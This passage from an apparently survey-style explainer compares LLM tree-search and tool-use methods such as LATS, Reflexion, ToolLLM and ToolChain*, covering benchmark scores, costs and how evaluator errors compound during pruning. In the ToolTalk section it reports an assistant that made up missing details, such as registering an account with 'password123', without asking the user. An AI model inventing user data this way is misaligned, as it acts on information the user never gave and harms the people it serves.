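LATS improved GPT-3.5, but a single answer from GPT-4 was more accurate and cost about a fifth as much. In the original paper, Zhou and colleagues reported 83.8% for LATS and 46.9% for chain of thought, a gap of 37 points. Kapoor and colleagues found much smaller gains of 6.5 and 2.2 points over a single answer. The original programming gain was too large to be luck, but much of it seems to have come from a weak baseline.

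The simple approaches may have had better tests. They checked programs against the examples supplied with each problem, while LATS and Reflexion also used tests written by the model. Faulty tests, already a problem in Reflexion's own experiments, may explain why both methods scored lower than a single answer. But this difference in tests doesn't show that tree search was responsible for the high scores, because a method that simply tries again when a reliable test fails scored higher.

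Kapoor and colleagues also explain why their scores differ from the published ones. An early version of the LATS paper reported 94.4% with GPT-4, but it left out four problems and checked programs against only some of the benchmark's tests, which raised the score by about 3 points. The later version covers all 164 problems and reports 92.7%, still higher than any of the five new runs. The Reflexion paper left out three problems and reported 91.0%, slightly above the method's best new run of 90.9%.

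Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether search and reflection help with harder programming work. HumanEval problems are short, and GPT-4 solves most of them on the first try, so there is little for a search to fix.

### Later results with a reasoning model

Taherkhani, Sepidband and colleagues ran tests on somewhat harder programming problems in *Automated Prompt Engineering for Cost-Effective Code Generation Using Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024). A 2025 version of the paper used o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. The HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks add many more tests to the original problems, so fewer wrong programs pass. BigCodeBench-Hard has longer tasks that use many software libraries.

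| Benchmark | o3-mini, one answer | Reflexion | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88% for $0.66 | 92% for $1.54 | 93% for $9.30 |
| MBPP+ | 68% for $1.25 | 72% for $3.48 | 74% for $17.58 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 35% for $0.87 | 37% for $3.02 | 39% for $19.00 |

Here both methods improved on a single answer. LATS beat Reflexion on all three benchmarks, but only by 1 or 2 points, and it used five to six times as many tokens. On HumanEval+, Reflexion used about 38,000 more tokens than a single answer for each additional problem it solved, while LATS used 275,000 more. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the figures were 277,000 for Reflexion and 1.1 million for LATS.

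Taherkhani and colleagues didn't include plain retries, so their results don't show whether the improvement came from the search or from more attempts. Their own method, which rewrites the problem description and tries again when a program fails, matched LATS on MBPP+ and beat it on the other two benchmarks, at 17% to 31% of LATS's cost.

A test on 500 maths problems also casts doubt on how much tree search adds to repeated sampling. In *DynaAct* (2025), RAP solved 51.6% of the problems in 64.5 seconds each, while a majority vote over 16 chains of thought solved 52.0% in 26.9 seconds each. DynaAct's own tree search solved 61.0% in 57.6 seconds each, so the result is stronger evidence against RAP's version of tree search than against tree search in general.

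### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

HumanEval and MBPP are now too easy to show which good methods are better than others. o3-mini solves 88% of HumanEval+ with a single answer, which leaves only about 20 problems for any method to improve on. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) reached 96.5% on MBPP with a tree search that draws its candidate steps from several different models, and 92.7% when all of those models were small enough to run on a home computer.

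With larger models, the same system solved 79% of HotPotQA questions, again with oracle feedback, and 72% of WebShop tasks, where human experts solved about 60%. But WebShop is still difficult for small models. The ones Bai and colleagues tested with Reflexion solved only about half of its tasks.

These scores are weak evidence of how far search methods have improved since LATS. Zhu and colleagues took their baselines from *MASTER* and describe them all as GPT-4 results, but the LATS scores again come from GPT-3.5. Their own system used GPT-4, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better search from the effect of much better models.

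Newer benchmarks more often report cost next to accuracy, as Kapoor and colleagues recommended. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) describes a setting AI companies now offer for how much a model reasons before it acts, which lets users buy extra computation without building a tree. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on designing software specifications, shows how expensive the last points can be. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.447 out of 1 at its maximum effort setting, the best result of 23 agents. At a lower setting it scored 0.274, or 61% as much, for a tenth of the cost.

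## What happens when the model misjudges its own partial work?

In a tree search, the evaluator's scores determine which nodes the program expands, which it prunes and which result it returns. Removing the language model's score hurt LATS more than any other change Zhou and colleagues tried.

A wrong score can make the program discard a branch that leads to the solution, use its search budget on a branch that doesn't, or find the right answer and then return a different one.

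*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Game of 24, with the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8. Suppose the evaluator gives 82 to the node with 7, 8 and 12 left, 80 to the node with 2, 7 and 8, and 76 to the node with 1, 4 and 7. Only the node with the lowest score can reach 24, because 4 × (7 − 1) = 24. A search that keeps two nodes discards it and spends the rest of its budget on nodes that can't reach 24. LATS would only postpone exploring it, because UCT never permanently excludes a node.

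Returning the wrong answer is a separate problem, as when Tree of Thoughts solved three more crosswords than it submitted.

### How errors compound

A correct branch has to survive every pruning decision on the way to the answer. If it survives each decision independently with probability p, it survives t decisions with probability pᵗ.

| Pruning decisions | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
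| 7 | 48% | 93% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

If each decision independently has a 90% chance of keeping the correct branch, the search is more likely than not to have lost that branch after seven decisions. To keep it 90% of the time over 20 decisions, the chance per decision would have to be about 99.5%. Long sequences of tool calls are therefore especially vulnerable to misjudgments.

The calculation is too pessimistic for tasks with many routes to the answer. If every decision offered two correct branches and the evaluator misjudged them independently, at least one would survive each decision with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, as in the right-hand column. But the same evaluator scores both branches, so it may reject both for the same reason.

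Qian and colleagues measured the effect on the problem of finding the shortest tour of 50 cities. A 14-billion-parameter model scored candidates for the next city, and an exact solver supplied the correct one. When the correct city wasn't the nearest, the model ranked it fifth on average. Keeping the top four candidates discarded it 64% of the time, and keeping the top six discarded it 39%. Keeping four candidates preserved the whole optimal route in none of 24 problems, and keeping six preserved it in one. This is a harsh test, since a route only slightly longer than the shortest counts as a failure.

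These results used the average of 16 scores for each candidate. With a single score, the correct city had the same average rank. Averaging reduces random variation between scores, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

### How accurate does the evaluator have to be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, looked for the accuracy at which tree search starts to pay off. Their models date from 2023, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the design separates the quality of the evaluator from the choice of search method. CodeLlama-13B, a small open model for code, wrote database queries in SQL for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for the maths problems of GSM8K. Three methods then used the same evaluator:

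- Re-ranking samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- Iterative correction revises the best program for up to ten rounds, much as Reflexion does.
- Tree search builds the program one clause or line at a time, using a form of MCTS that completes each partial program before scoring it.

Chen and colleagues simulated an evaluator whose accuracy they could control. A program computed the true score from the benchmark's answer and returned it with a set probability. Otherwise, it returned the inverse, so that 1 became 0. When this probability was 0.8 or lower, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 0.9, its results rose sharply and it outperformed both.

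Even with a perfect evaluator, tree search solved only 29.3% of the questions on Bird and iterative correction 32.7%, although this difference could be due to chance. Iterative correction solved 25 questions that tree search missed. In 12 of them, tree search had picked the wrong step from several with the same score. Such ties are common early on, when the search hasn't yet found a correct program and every step scores 0.

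Chen and colleagues then measured how often real language models, used as evaluators, scored a correct program above an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was about 76% on the two SQL benchmarks and 94% on GSM8K. GPT-3.5's accuracy on Spider was 67%, which rose to 90% when a program rejected queries that failed to run and showed the model the results of the others. The table gives the percentage of Spider questions each method answered correctly.

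| Evaluator | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-3.5, with query results | 67.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Perfect (simulated) | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |

CodeLlama alone, writing one query with greedy decoding, got 62.3%. All three methods therefore did worse than this baseline when they relied on GPT-3.5's unaided judgment. Tree search didn't significantly beat re-ranking on any of the benchmarks with a real evaluator. It was also slower, taking 263 to 405 seconds per Bird question, compared with 16 to 24 for re-ranking.

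On Spider, with the best evaluator, tree search failed on 28 questions that re-ranking got right. In 17 of them, the evaluator gave a wrong query the higher score, and in the other 11 the search stopped before finding a correct one. Iterative correction failed on 37 questions that re-ranking got right. In 15 of those, it had already written the correct query but replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

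Anjum (2025), in *When Reasoning Beats Scale*, repeated the Spider test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason before answering. The model ranked pairs of queries correctly 51% of the time, and 78% when a program first rejected queries that failed to run. TinyLlama, a smaller model without such training, also reached 78% with that check, so nearly all of that accuracy came from the check. The reasoning model chose a correct final query 56% of the time, against 54% for CodeLlama-13B. Anjum tested only re-ranking, so the results don't show whether a reasoning model can guide a tree search.

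### When extra attempts beat extra search

A model trained as an evaluator can still mislead a search. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) trained such evaluators for two 7-billion-parameter models. They compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct.

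When each method produced one solution, beam search outscored repeated sampling, by more than 20 points in one setting. With 32 solutions each, beam search trailed by about 5 to 10 points on GSM8K and 20 to 30 on MATH, even though it generated eight candidates for every step it kept and so produced far more text.

Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of the failed searches to selection. At some step in each of these, the search kept eight of 64 candidates but discarded every one that could still have led to the right answer. The other searches failed because the model hadn't generated a usable step.

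With one type of evaluator and 32 solutions, beam search's deficit grew from 3 points on the easiest MATH problems to 24 on the hardest. Pruning therefore did the most harm on hard problems, where effective search would be most useful. In their survey, Wei and colleagues recommend tree search mainly for tasks where a program can check final answers reliably or the evaluator is highly accurate.

### Searching with the model's own feedback

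Huang and colleagues had found that models revise their reasoning poorly without outside feedback. *A Study on Leveraging Search and Self-Feedback for Agent Reasoning* (K, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a search could work with the model's own feedback. In its version of MCTS, every node is a complete solution and every child is a revision of its parent. The model critiques and scores each solution itself.

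After ten iterations on a GSM8K problem, the program had to choose one answer from the tree. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for each way of choosing. In the last row, the search used the correct answer to decide when to stop and what to return.

| How the program chose | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, one answer | 81.3 | 42.6 | 86.6 | 75.7 |
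| Random node | 75.1 | 45.0 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Highest self-assigned score | 77.6 | 46.9 | 85.4 | 68.5 |
| Majority vote over all nodes | 88.3 | 60.8 | 90.5 | 78.6 |
| Ground truth | 95.8 | 82.0 | 96.4 | 92.3 |

Choosing by the model's own score was barely better than choosing at random, and for Claude 3 Haiku it was slightly worse. The trees often contained the right answer, but the scores didn't identify it. A majority vote was better for all four models. Weighting the votes by the scores never helped, and one weighting cut Llama 3's accuracy to 42%.

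The vote's success doesn't show that the tree was useful. K and colleagues compared it with a single answer, not with self-consistency over the same number of independent answers.

They also tested ToolTalk, a set of conversations in which an assistant must decide when to call a tool and when to ask the user for more information. The search scored possible calls without running them, because some could not have been undone. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of the assistant's calls that were right with the share of the required calls it made.

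| Method | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 70.6 | 63.8 |
| Search with self-feedback | 55.9 | 60.5 |
| With instructions to penalize invented details | 56.6 | 58.2 |
| With hand-labeled examples | 68.9 | 61.5 |
| With a separate check of every argument | 63.2 | 66.3 |

Search made both models worse. The assistant commonly made up missing information instead of asking the user for it. For example, when a user asked for a new account, it registered one with the password "password123". The feedback model often failed to flag such inventions.

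The separate check tested whether the user had provided each argument. It reduced the number of invented arguments but made Sonnet ask for confirmation it didn't need. Haiku with this check was the only combination that scored higher than the same model without search, and the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. Majority voting didn't make the search effective here, with F1 scores of 53.2 for Sonnet and 62.7 for Haiku.

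### Pruning only when the gap is large

PAC-CF, the method of Qian and colleagues, leaves the evaluator unchanged and prunes more cautiously. Instead of keeping a fixed number of candidates, it discards only those that score far below the leader. It learns how far is safe from practice tasks:

1. Run the ordinary search on the practice tasks, without PAC-CF.
2. Use a verifier to label the candidates that led to a correct solution.
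3. At each decision that had such a candidate, measure how far the best of them scored below the leader.
4. Record the largest of these gaps for each task.
5. Sort the recorded gaps and choose a threshold that covers 95% of tasks, with a small correction for the number of practice tasks.

In the example with 4, 7, 8 and 8, the good node is 82 − 76 = 6 points behind the leader, so a threshold of 6 or more would save it. Using the largest gap from each task accounts for compounding, because a correct path has to survive even the decision where it trails by the most. For new tasks of the same kind, the method guarantees at least a 95% probability that some valid candidate survives at every decision that offers one. Strictly, this holds only for the path the search would have taken without PAC-CF, since pruning changes which nodes come up later.

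Qian and colleagues also show that collecting more scores isn't enough when the evaluator's average score for a candidate can differ from the candidate's true value by up to L. Even with unlimited scores, the safe elimination rule they analyze is only certain to remove candidates whose true value is more than 4L below the best. If L is 5 points, only candidates more than 20 points worse than the best are certain to be removed.

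PAC-CF mainly saves a modest amount of computation. In tests with five search methods, including LATS, on the Game of 24, block stacking and planning with tools, it reduced model requests by 6% to 9% on average and tokens by 7% to 10%. The average score rose by 1.1 points with a limit of 100 requests per task, but by only 0.2 points with a limit of 500, which could be due to chance. Scores in the Game of 24 fell by 1 to 2 points. Much of the benefit came from one method, ToolTree, and without it the average change in score ranged from +0.3 to −0.9 points.

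It requires no model training, but it needs practice tasks with verifier labels, and a new threshold whenever the evaluator, the search method or the type of task changes.

### Counting ideas instead of wordings

UCT's exploration bonus depends on visit counts, which can mislead in a tree of text because two branches may express the same idea in different words. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a maths problem where the search had visited one branch eight times and two others once each. One of the two reworded the substitution from the first branch, while the other used a new approach, yet UCT gave both the same bonus. Their theoretical analysis shows that if every inferior option appears in m wordings, counting each wording separately eventually makes the search lose m times as much reward as counting them together.

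Their method replaces the visit count in the bonus with a learned estimate. A small network takes the language model's internal representation of each step as input. Each time a representation appears in training, the program pairs it with a new random list of +1s and −1s and trains the network to predict that list. For a representation that has appeared n times, the best prediction is the average of its n lists, whose squared entries have a mean of about 1/n, so small outputs indicate a familiar idea. Similar ideas have similar representations, so different wordings of an idea can share a count.

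On five sets of competition maths problems, the learned counts raised average accuracy from 27.8% to 32.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.1% to 66.5% with Qwen3-4B, two small open models. Part of these gains came from better training. When Zhang and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the counts used at test time, the gains were 3.8 and 2.7 points. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the same change added only about half a point. The search trees for these questions had fewer distinct branches, so the search had less repetition to avoid.

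The theory assumes that counts grow as the search proceeds, but Zhang and colleagues froze the network at test time. The bonus therefore favors ideas that were rare in training, whether or not the current search has already tried them.

Learned counts can stop a search from exploring the same bad idea in different wordings, but they don't correct the evaluator's scores. They also require training, which took about 100 hours on eight GPUs for the maths models. The count network needs no labeled data because its targets are random, but the language model's training used problems with known answers.

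### Predicting a result before scoring the action

In *SPIRAL*, Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues (2026) try to give the evaluator more information to judge. They prompt one language model in three roles within MCTS. A planner proposes an action, a simulator predicts what the tool would return, and a critic scores the action. The program averages the critic's score with a simple validity score and passes the average up the tree without playing the task to its end. This requires no training or labeled data.

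With Llama 4 Maverick, SPIRAL reached 83.6% on a benchmark of everyday tools, compared with 67.4% for LATS and about 61% for Tree of Thoughts. Each method ran only on the tasks that a single chain of thought had failed, as judged by the benchmark's answers, and the percentages include the tasks that chain of thought had already solved. With Qwen 2.5 72B, which solved most tasks without search, SPIRAL's lead over LATS shrank to 3 points.

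Removing parts of the method shows how much it depends on the simulator. The results are percentages of tasks solved on a second benchmark, which involves planning with Hugging Face AI models as tools.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | 92.5 | 76.4 |
| Plain MCTS | 89.4 | 73.4 |
| SPIRAL without the simulator | 69.5 | 55.3 |
| SPIRAL with the same reward for every action | 89.1 | 74.4 |
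| Full SPIRAL | 97.4 | 93.0 |

Plain MCTS did worse than a single chain of thought with both models, and raising its budget from 15 to 50 iterations made almost no difference. SPIRAL without its simulator did much worse than plain MCTS, which suggests that the critic's scores are useful only when the search also has predicted results. But on the everyday tools, removing the simulator lowered SPIRAL's score by only 5 points with Llama 3.3 and 2 with Llama 4.

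SPIRAL's simulator, like RAP's world model, never runs the tool, so the critic may reward an action for a simulated result that the real tool would not return.

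## Why did these methods use so few tools?

Reflexion and LATS used few tools mainly because they took their tasks and actions from ReAct and existing benchmarks. Tree of Thoughts used none because Yao and colleagues wanted to see how far a model could get with its own reasoning. More tools would also have taken up space in short prompts and made partial results harder to score. But tree search doesn't require a small tool library. In the same year, *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) and *ToolChain* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined it with larger collections of APIs.

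### What each method could call

| Method | Task | What the agent could use |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | All tasks | No tools |
| Reflexion | HotPotQA | Wikipedia search and lookup |
| Reflexion | ALFWorld | Household commands, such as `go to`, `open`, `take` and `use` |
| Reflexion | WebShop | Product search and clicks |
| Reflexion | Programming | An interpreter or compiler that runs the code against tests |
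| LATS | HotPotQA | `search`, `lookup` and `finish` |
| LATS | WebShop | Product search and seven kinds of click, such as choosing an option or buying |
| LATS | Programming | Tests that run on each complete program |
| LATS | Game of 24 | No tools |

The agents rarely had to decide which tool to use. On HotPotQA, `finish` only submits the answer, and the other two actions read the same website. In the programming tasks, the surrounding program runs the tests after every draft, so the model has no tool to choose.

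The difficulty was mostly in choosing the arguments to each action, such as what to search for or which product to open. WebShop has only two basic actions, searching and clicking, but its catalogue contains 1.18 million products.

Reflexion and LATS retrieved text from Wikipedia, but none of the three methods used a calculator, even though a common summary lists both retrievers and calculators among their simple tools. Zhou and colleagues mention calculators only when describing other research, citing Toolformer, a model trained to call a handful of simple tools. An overview by Zhuang and colleagues lists three tools for ReAct, five for Toolformer, ten for the web-browsing model WebGPT, and 38 for GeneGPT, which queries genetics databases.

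In the Game of 24, the model did the arithmetic itself under both Tree of Thoughts and LATS. A calculator would have prevented some errors, but a code interpreter would have made the tree search unnecessary, because a short program can try every sequence of steps in a fraction of a second. Four numbers form six pairs, and there are six ways to combine each pair (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are 36 possible first steps. There are then 18 options for the second step and six for the third, which makes 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences.

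Yao and colleagues also note that specialized programs with large-scale retrieval can solve crosswords more easily. They deliberately left out such help, but suggest that retrieval or web access could be useful when the model lacks a fact.

### Reasons the authors give

LATS uses ReAct's Wikipedia actions unchanged, and its depth limit of seven also comes from earlier work. For WebShop, Zhou and colleagues used the actions that came with the benchmark. Shinn and colleagues ran the same 134 ALFWorld tasks as ReAct, with the same example trajectories. Both groups more likely wanted a fair comparison than a small set of tools, since a higher score is easier to credit to search or reflection when the actions stay the same. Neither group says it chose these benchmarks because they had few tools.

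Agents at the time also learned to use their tools from examples in the prompt. Shinn and colleagues explain that training the model with reinforcement learning instead takes far more computation and time. Their ALFWorld prompt includes two complete trajectories, which help the agent avoid syntax errors in its commands. Zhou and colleagues gave every method three examples on HotPotQA, which is enough to demonstrate all three Wikipedia actions but too few to demonstrate 60 different tools.

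Prompt length was another constraint. Shinn and colleagues kept at most three reflections in memory to keep the prompt within the model's limit. They give this reason only for reflections, but long tool descriptions would have competed for the same space.

LATS runs every action it considers, so it also needs calls that use few resources and can be undone, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. This makes it a poor fit for tools with lasting effects, such as one that sends an email.

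Shinn and colleagues describe a related problem with programming tasks. Reflexion relies on tests with a known correct output, and these are hard to write for a function that calls an outside API or returns a different result each time.

### Reasons that can be inferred

Other likely reasons don't appear in the three papers, but their prompts and the experience of Qin and colleagues support them.

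One reason is that each tool description adds to the text a search has to process. LATS describes the three Wikipedia actions in both the prompt for choosing a step and the prompt for evaluating it. If a library had 61 tools and each description took 100 tokens, the descriptions would add 6,100 tokens to every prompt. A seven-step trajectory with five candidates per step needs 35 evaluations, so the evaluation prompts alone would contain 213,500 tokens of tool descriptions, more than LATS used on average to solve a HotPotQA question.

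Tool results also take up space. Qin and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2, an open model that could process 4,096 tokens at a time. Their API responses needed more, so they extended the limit to 8,192 and shortened any response longer than 1,024 tokens. Even then, seven responses of 1,024 tokens would leave only about 1,000 for the task, the tool descriptions and the model's own text.

The number of calls also matters when tools cost money or fail. With 50 trajectories of seven steps and five candidates per step, LATS can make up to 1,750 calls for one question. At one cent per call, that would cost $17.50.

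Many real tools were also unreliable. Qin and colleagues started with 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and kept only 16,464, or 31%. They removed those that didn't work, responded too slowly or returned poor output such as error messages.

The evaluator also has to interpret what a tool returns. In LATS, a worked example in the evaluation prompt for Wikipedia gives a first search 10 out of 10, on the grounds that simple searches for a single entity work best. The designers could write this advice because they knew how Wikipedia search behaves. Without such guidance for an unfamiliar tool, the model would have to judge whether an empty result came from a bad query, a temporary fault or a real lack of data.

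Finished tasks are also harder to score. Qin and colleagues couldn't check solutions against fixed answers, as HotPotQA allows, because the data behind the APIs changes and each task has many possible solutions. Instead, they used ChatGPT as the judge, with a majority vote over at least four judgments. Its verdicts on whether a solution succeeded agreed with human verdicts 87.1% of the time. Human experts often disagreed with one another about which of two solutions was better.

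### How a larger library affects the search

With three action names and seven steps, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sequences of names. HotPotQA has fewer because `finish` ends the task, and only 127 sequences end with `finish` within seven steps. With 61 tools and 20 steps, there are 61²⁰, or about 5 × 10³⁵. These figures count only the names, and every tool that accepts free text adds a practically unlimited number of possible arguments.

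LATS samples n candidates at each node, however many tools there are, so it doesn't try all 5 × 10³⁵ sequences, which no program could do. With n = 5, a complete tree of seven steps has 5⁷ = 78,125 paths whether the library has three tools or 3,000, and LATS explores only a small part of that tree. A larger library therefore doesn't directly increase the number of branches, but the five candidates might not include the right tool.

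Suppose each step requires one particular tool, and each sample has a probability p of choosing it. If the samples are independent, the chance that the right tool is among the candidates at all t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᵗ

With n = 5, this gives:

| Chance of the right tool per sample (p) | Found at one step | Found at all 7 steps | Found at all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 80% | 53% |
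| 0.3 | 83% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 0.2% | Less than 0.0001% |

These are upper limits on the chance of success, because the evaluator must also recognize the right candidate and the call must have the right arguments. The estimate is too high if the five samples tend to repeat the same mistake, and too low if several tools would work or the agent can take a different route to the answer.

The size of the library affects p but doesn't determine it. If the model chose at random, five samples would include the right tool 87% of the time with three tools and only 8% of the time with 61. A model that understands the descriptions should do much better. But similar tools and vague descriptions make the choice harder, and both are more common in large libraries.

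A designer can compensate for a low p by sampling more. At p = 0.1, finding the right tool at all seven steps 80% of the time would take 33 samples per step instead of five, or 231 per trajectory instead of 35. Raising p usually takes less compute, for example by showing the model only the tools relevant to the task.

### ToolLLM: depth-first search with real APIs

Qin and colleagues used tree search to collect training data. They had ChatGPT write instructions that required APIs from their collection, and then search for a sequence of calls that fulfilled each instruction. The 16,464 APIs belonged to 3,451 packages, such as a hotel booking package with separate APIs for searching and viewing details. Each API has its own name, description and arguments, so it is a separate tool for the model.

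Their search works as follows:

1. The model writes a thought, the name of an API and its arguments.
2. The program calls the real API and adds the response to the text.
3. The model continues from there until it calls one of two special functions, "Finish with Final Answer" or "Finish by Giving Up".
4. If it gives up, the program abandons that node and creates a new branch. It shows the model the earlier attempts and asks for something different.

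Unlike the depth-first search in Tree of Thoughts, this search doesn't score and sort the candidates. Sorting n candidates by comparing two at a time takes roughly n log n model calls, and Qin and colleagues found that the first candidate usually ranked highest anyway. The only evaluation during the search is the model's decision to continue or give up. If it never gives up, the search makes the same model calls as a single ReAct attempt.

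Asking for a different step also reduces the risk of drawing the same wrong tool five times, which independent sampling does nothing to prevent.

Qin and colleagues compared the search with a single ReAct attempt and with repeated ReAct attempts that together cost as much as the search. The table gives the percentage of instructions that ChatGPT, which was both agent and judge, marked as passed.

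| APIs needed | One ReAct attempt | Repeated ReAct, same cost | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one package | 37.8 | 49.4 | 58.0 |
| From several packages in one broad category | 40.6 | 49.4 | 70.6 |
| From several packages in one narrower collection | 27.6 | 34.6 | 62.8 |
| Average | 35.3 | 44.5 | 63.8 |

This is better evidence for tree search than a comparison with a single attempt, because both methods had the same budget. Tree search beat repeated ReAct attempts by 19 points on average, and by 28 points on the tasks where ReAct did worst. But the search also showed the model its earlier attempts, while each repeated ReAct attempt was made without seeing the others. Some of the gain may come from asking the model to try something different, as in Reflexion, rather than from returning to an intermediate step.

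The scoring rules may also have favored the search. An agent that gave up could still pass if it had tried all the available APIs and received nothing useful, but it failed if it had tried only a few. A method that makes more calls before giving up could therefore pass more often without completing more tasks.

GPT-4 improved less with the search, from 57.2% to 71.1%, but started from a higher score. ToolLLaMA, which Qin and colleagues trained on 126,486 successful solutions, improved from 29.0% to 66.7%. The baseline in these comparisons was a single ReAct attempt, so the gains include the benefit of trying more than once.

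Each search in ToolLLM had access to only a few APIs, although people sometimes describe it as a search over the whole collection of more than 16,000. For instructions that involved several packages, Qin and colleagues picked two to five packages and at most three APIs from each, so the model had no more than 15 to choose from. In most of the tests, they gave the model the same APIs they had used to create the instruction.

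Another, more realistic test used a separate model, the retriever, to select the APIs. The retriever converts the instruction and every API's documentation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the five APIs whose lists are most similar to the instruction's. On a ranking measure that reaches 100 when all the relevant APIs come first, it scored 84.9. OpenAI's general-purpose model for such comparisons scored 45.4, and keyword matching scored 17.0.

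With these five APIs, ToolLLaMA passed 67.3% of the instructions, compared with 66.7% when it received the original set. Reducing the collection to five candidates therefore did not measurably lower the pass rate. Qin and colleagues suggest that the retriever sometimes found a better API than the one they had intended.

### ToolChain*: planning calls before making them

ToolChain* applies a version of the A* algorithm to sequences of API calls. Zhuang and colleagues tested it on four sets of tasks with 15 to 108 functions each. (Their benchmark is called ToolBench, as is the dataset in *ToolLLM*, but the two are unrelated.)

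Each node is a planned call, and each path from the root is a partial plan. The program repeatedly picks the unexplored node with the lowest total cost, samples ten possible next calls, removes duplicates and computes the cost of each new node. The total cost is

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where n is the node, g(n) is the cost of the plan so far, and h(n) estimates the cost of the remaining steps. Every call in the plan adds to g(n):

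step cost = √((1 − M) × (1 − F))

M measures how closely the plan up to that call matches a successful plan in memory. It is the number of calls that occur in both plans in the same order, divided by the length of the shorter plan. F is the share of the ten samples that proposed the call, as in LATS's self-consistency score. The memory starts with a few example plans and grows as the system completes tasks, so the system needs a signal showing which plans succeeded.

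The estimate h(n) has the same form. It replaces M with the typical position of the call in remembered plans, since a call that usually comes late suggests that the task is nearly finished. To replace F, the model predicts the remaining steps, and the program calculates what share of the complete plan is already done. Zhuang and colleagues chose this calculation because models tend to be overconfident when asked directly how promising a step is.

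For example, suppose three of a plan's four calls match a stored plan, and four of the ten samples proposed the latest call. That call adds √(0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39 to the plan's total. If similar calls usually come 60% of the way through stored plans, and the model predicts four more steps, so that half the plan is done, the estimate for the remaining steps adds √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.45. If the first three calls added a combined 0.30, the total is about 1.13. The program extends this plan next only if no other unexplored node has a lower total.

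Like Tree of Thoughts, ToolChain* lacks A*'s guarantee of finding the lowest-cost solution, because its estimate can exceed the true remaining cost. For example, a plan that matches a remembered success at every step has a cost of zero, but the estimate for its remaining steps can be above zero. Even the lowest-cost plan may not work, because the costs measure similarity to remembered successes and agreement among samples rather than correctness.

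The program runs the plan only after the search has finished. Rejected branches therefore have no side effects, and the search doesn't need a way to undo calls. But the nodes contain no observations, so the search can't adapt to what a tool returns. This approach works better when the agent can plan the calls in advance, such as when setting the filters for a home search, than when each call depends on the last result.

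The table shows the results with GPT-3.5, in percent. AdaPlanner revises its plan after feedback from the environment but doesn't build a tree. The MCTS baseline is based on RAP.

| Task set | Functions | Tasks | AdaPlanner | Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | MCTS | ToolChain* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home search | 15 | 100 | 90.0 | 83.0 | 85.0 | 93.0 |
| Trip booking | 20 | 120 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
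| Household activities | 40 | 100 | 20.7 | 21.8 | 24.4 | 28.6 |
| Google Sheets | 108 | 70 | 55.7 | 48.6 | 62.9 | 61.4 |
| Average | | | 63.5 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 68.5 |

ToolChain* had the best average, but its lead over MCTS on each of the first three task sets was less than two standard errors. On Google Sheets, MCTS solved one more task than ToolChain*. With GPT-4, the averages were 74.7% for ToolChain* and 72.1% for MCTS.

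The difference in speed was larger. With GPT-3.5, ToolChain* was about five times as fast as MCTS, because it adds one step at a time while MCTS simulates each plan to its end. It was also 37% faster than Tree of Thoughts with breadth-first search.

The cost of the plan so far was the most important part of the cost function. Removing it lowered the average from 68.5% to 40.3%, because the search then favored plans just for being short. Removing the estimate of the remaining cost lowered the average to 62.3%. The model's own proposals mattered more than the remembered plans. Removing either the sample counts or the imagined plans lowered the average by about 7 points, while removing either use of memory lowered it by about 3.

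Zhou and colleagues cite ToolChain* and call MCTS a more principled search algorithm than A*. But neither their experiments nor those of Zhuang and colleagues compared LATS with ToolChain*, so neither paper shows which system is better.

The results don't suggest that tree search works only with small tool libraries. MCTS did worse than AdaPlanner with 15 and 20 functions but better with 40 and 108. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger number of possible actions, which makes exploring alternatives more useful. They also note that the two smaller task sets returned precise error messages, which helped AdaPlanner correct its plans, so library size may not be the main cause. Using a tree was not enough by itself, since Tree of Thoughts did worse than AdaPlanner on Google Sheets.

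## How can tree search handle dozens or thousands of tools?

A search over a large tool library has to keep irrelevant tools out of the tree without losing the few that the task needs. LATS lets the model choose the tools and runs every call the model proposes. Later systems narrow the choice first. Some retrieve a short list of tools or predict which calls will be useful. Others divide the task into stages that each need only a few tools, or train the model on the library.

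### ToolTree: scoring a call before and after making it

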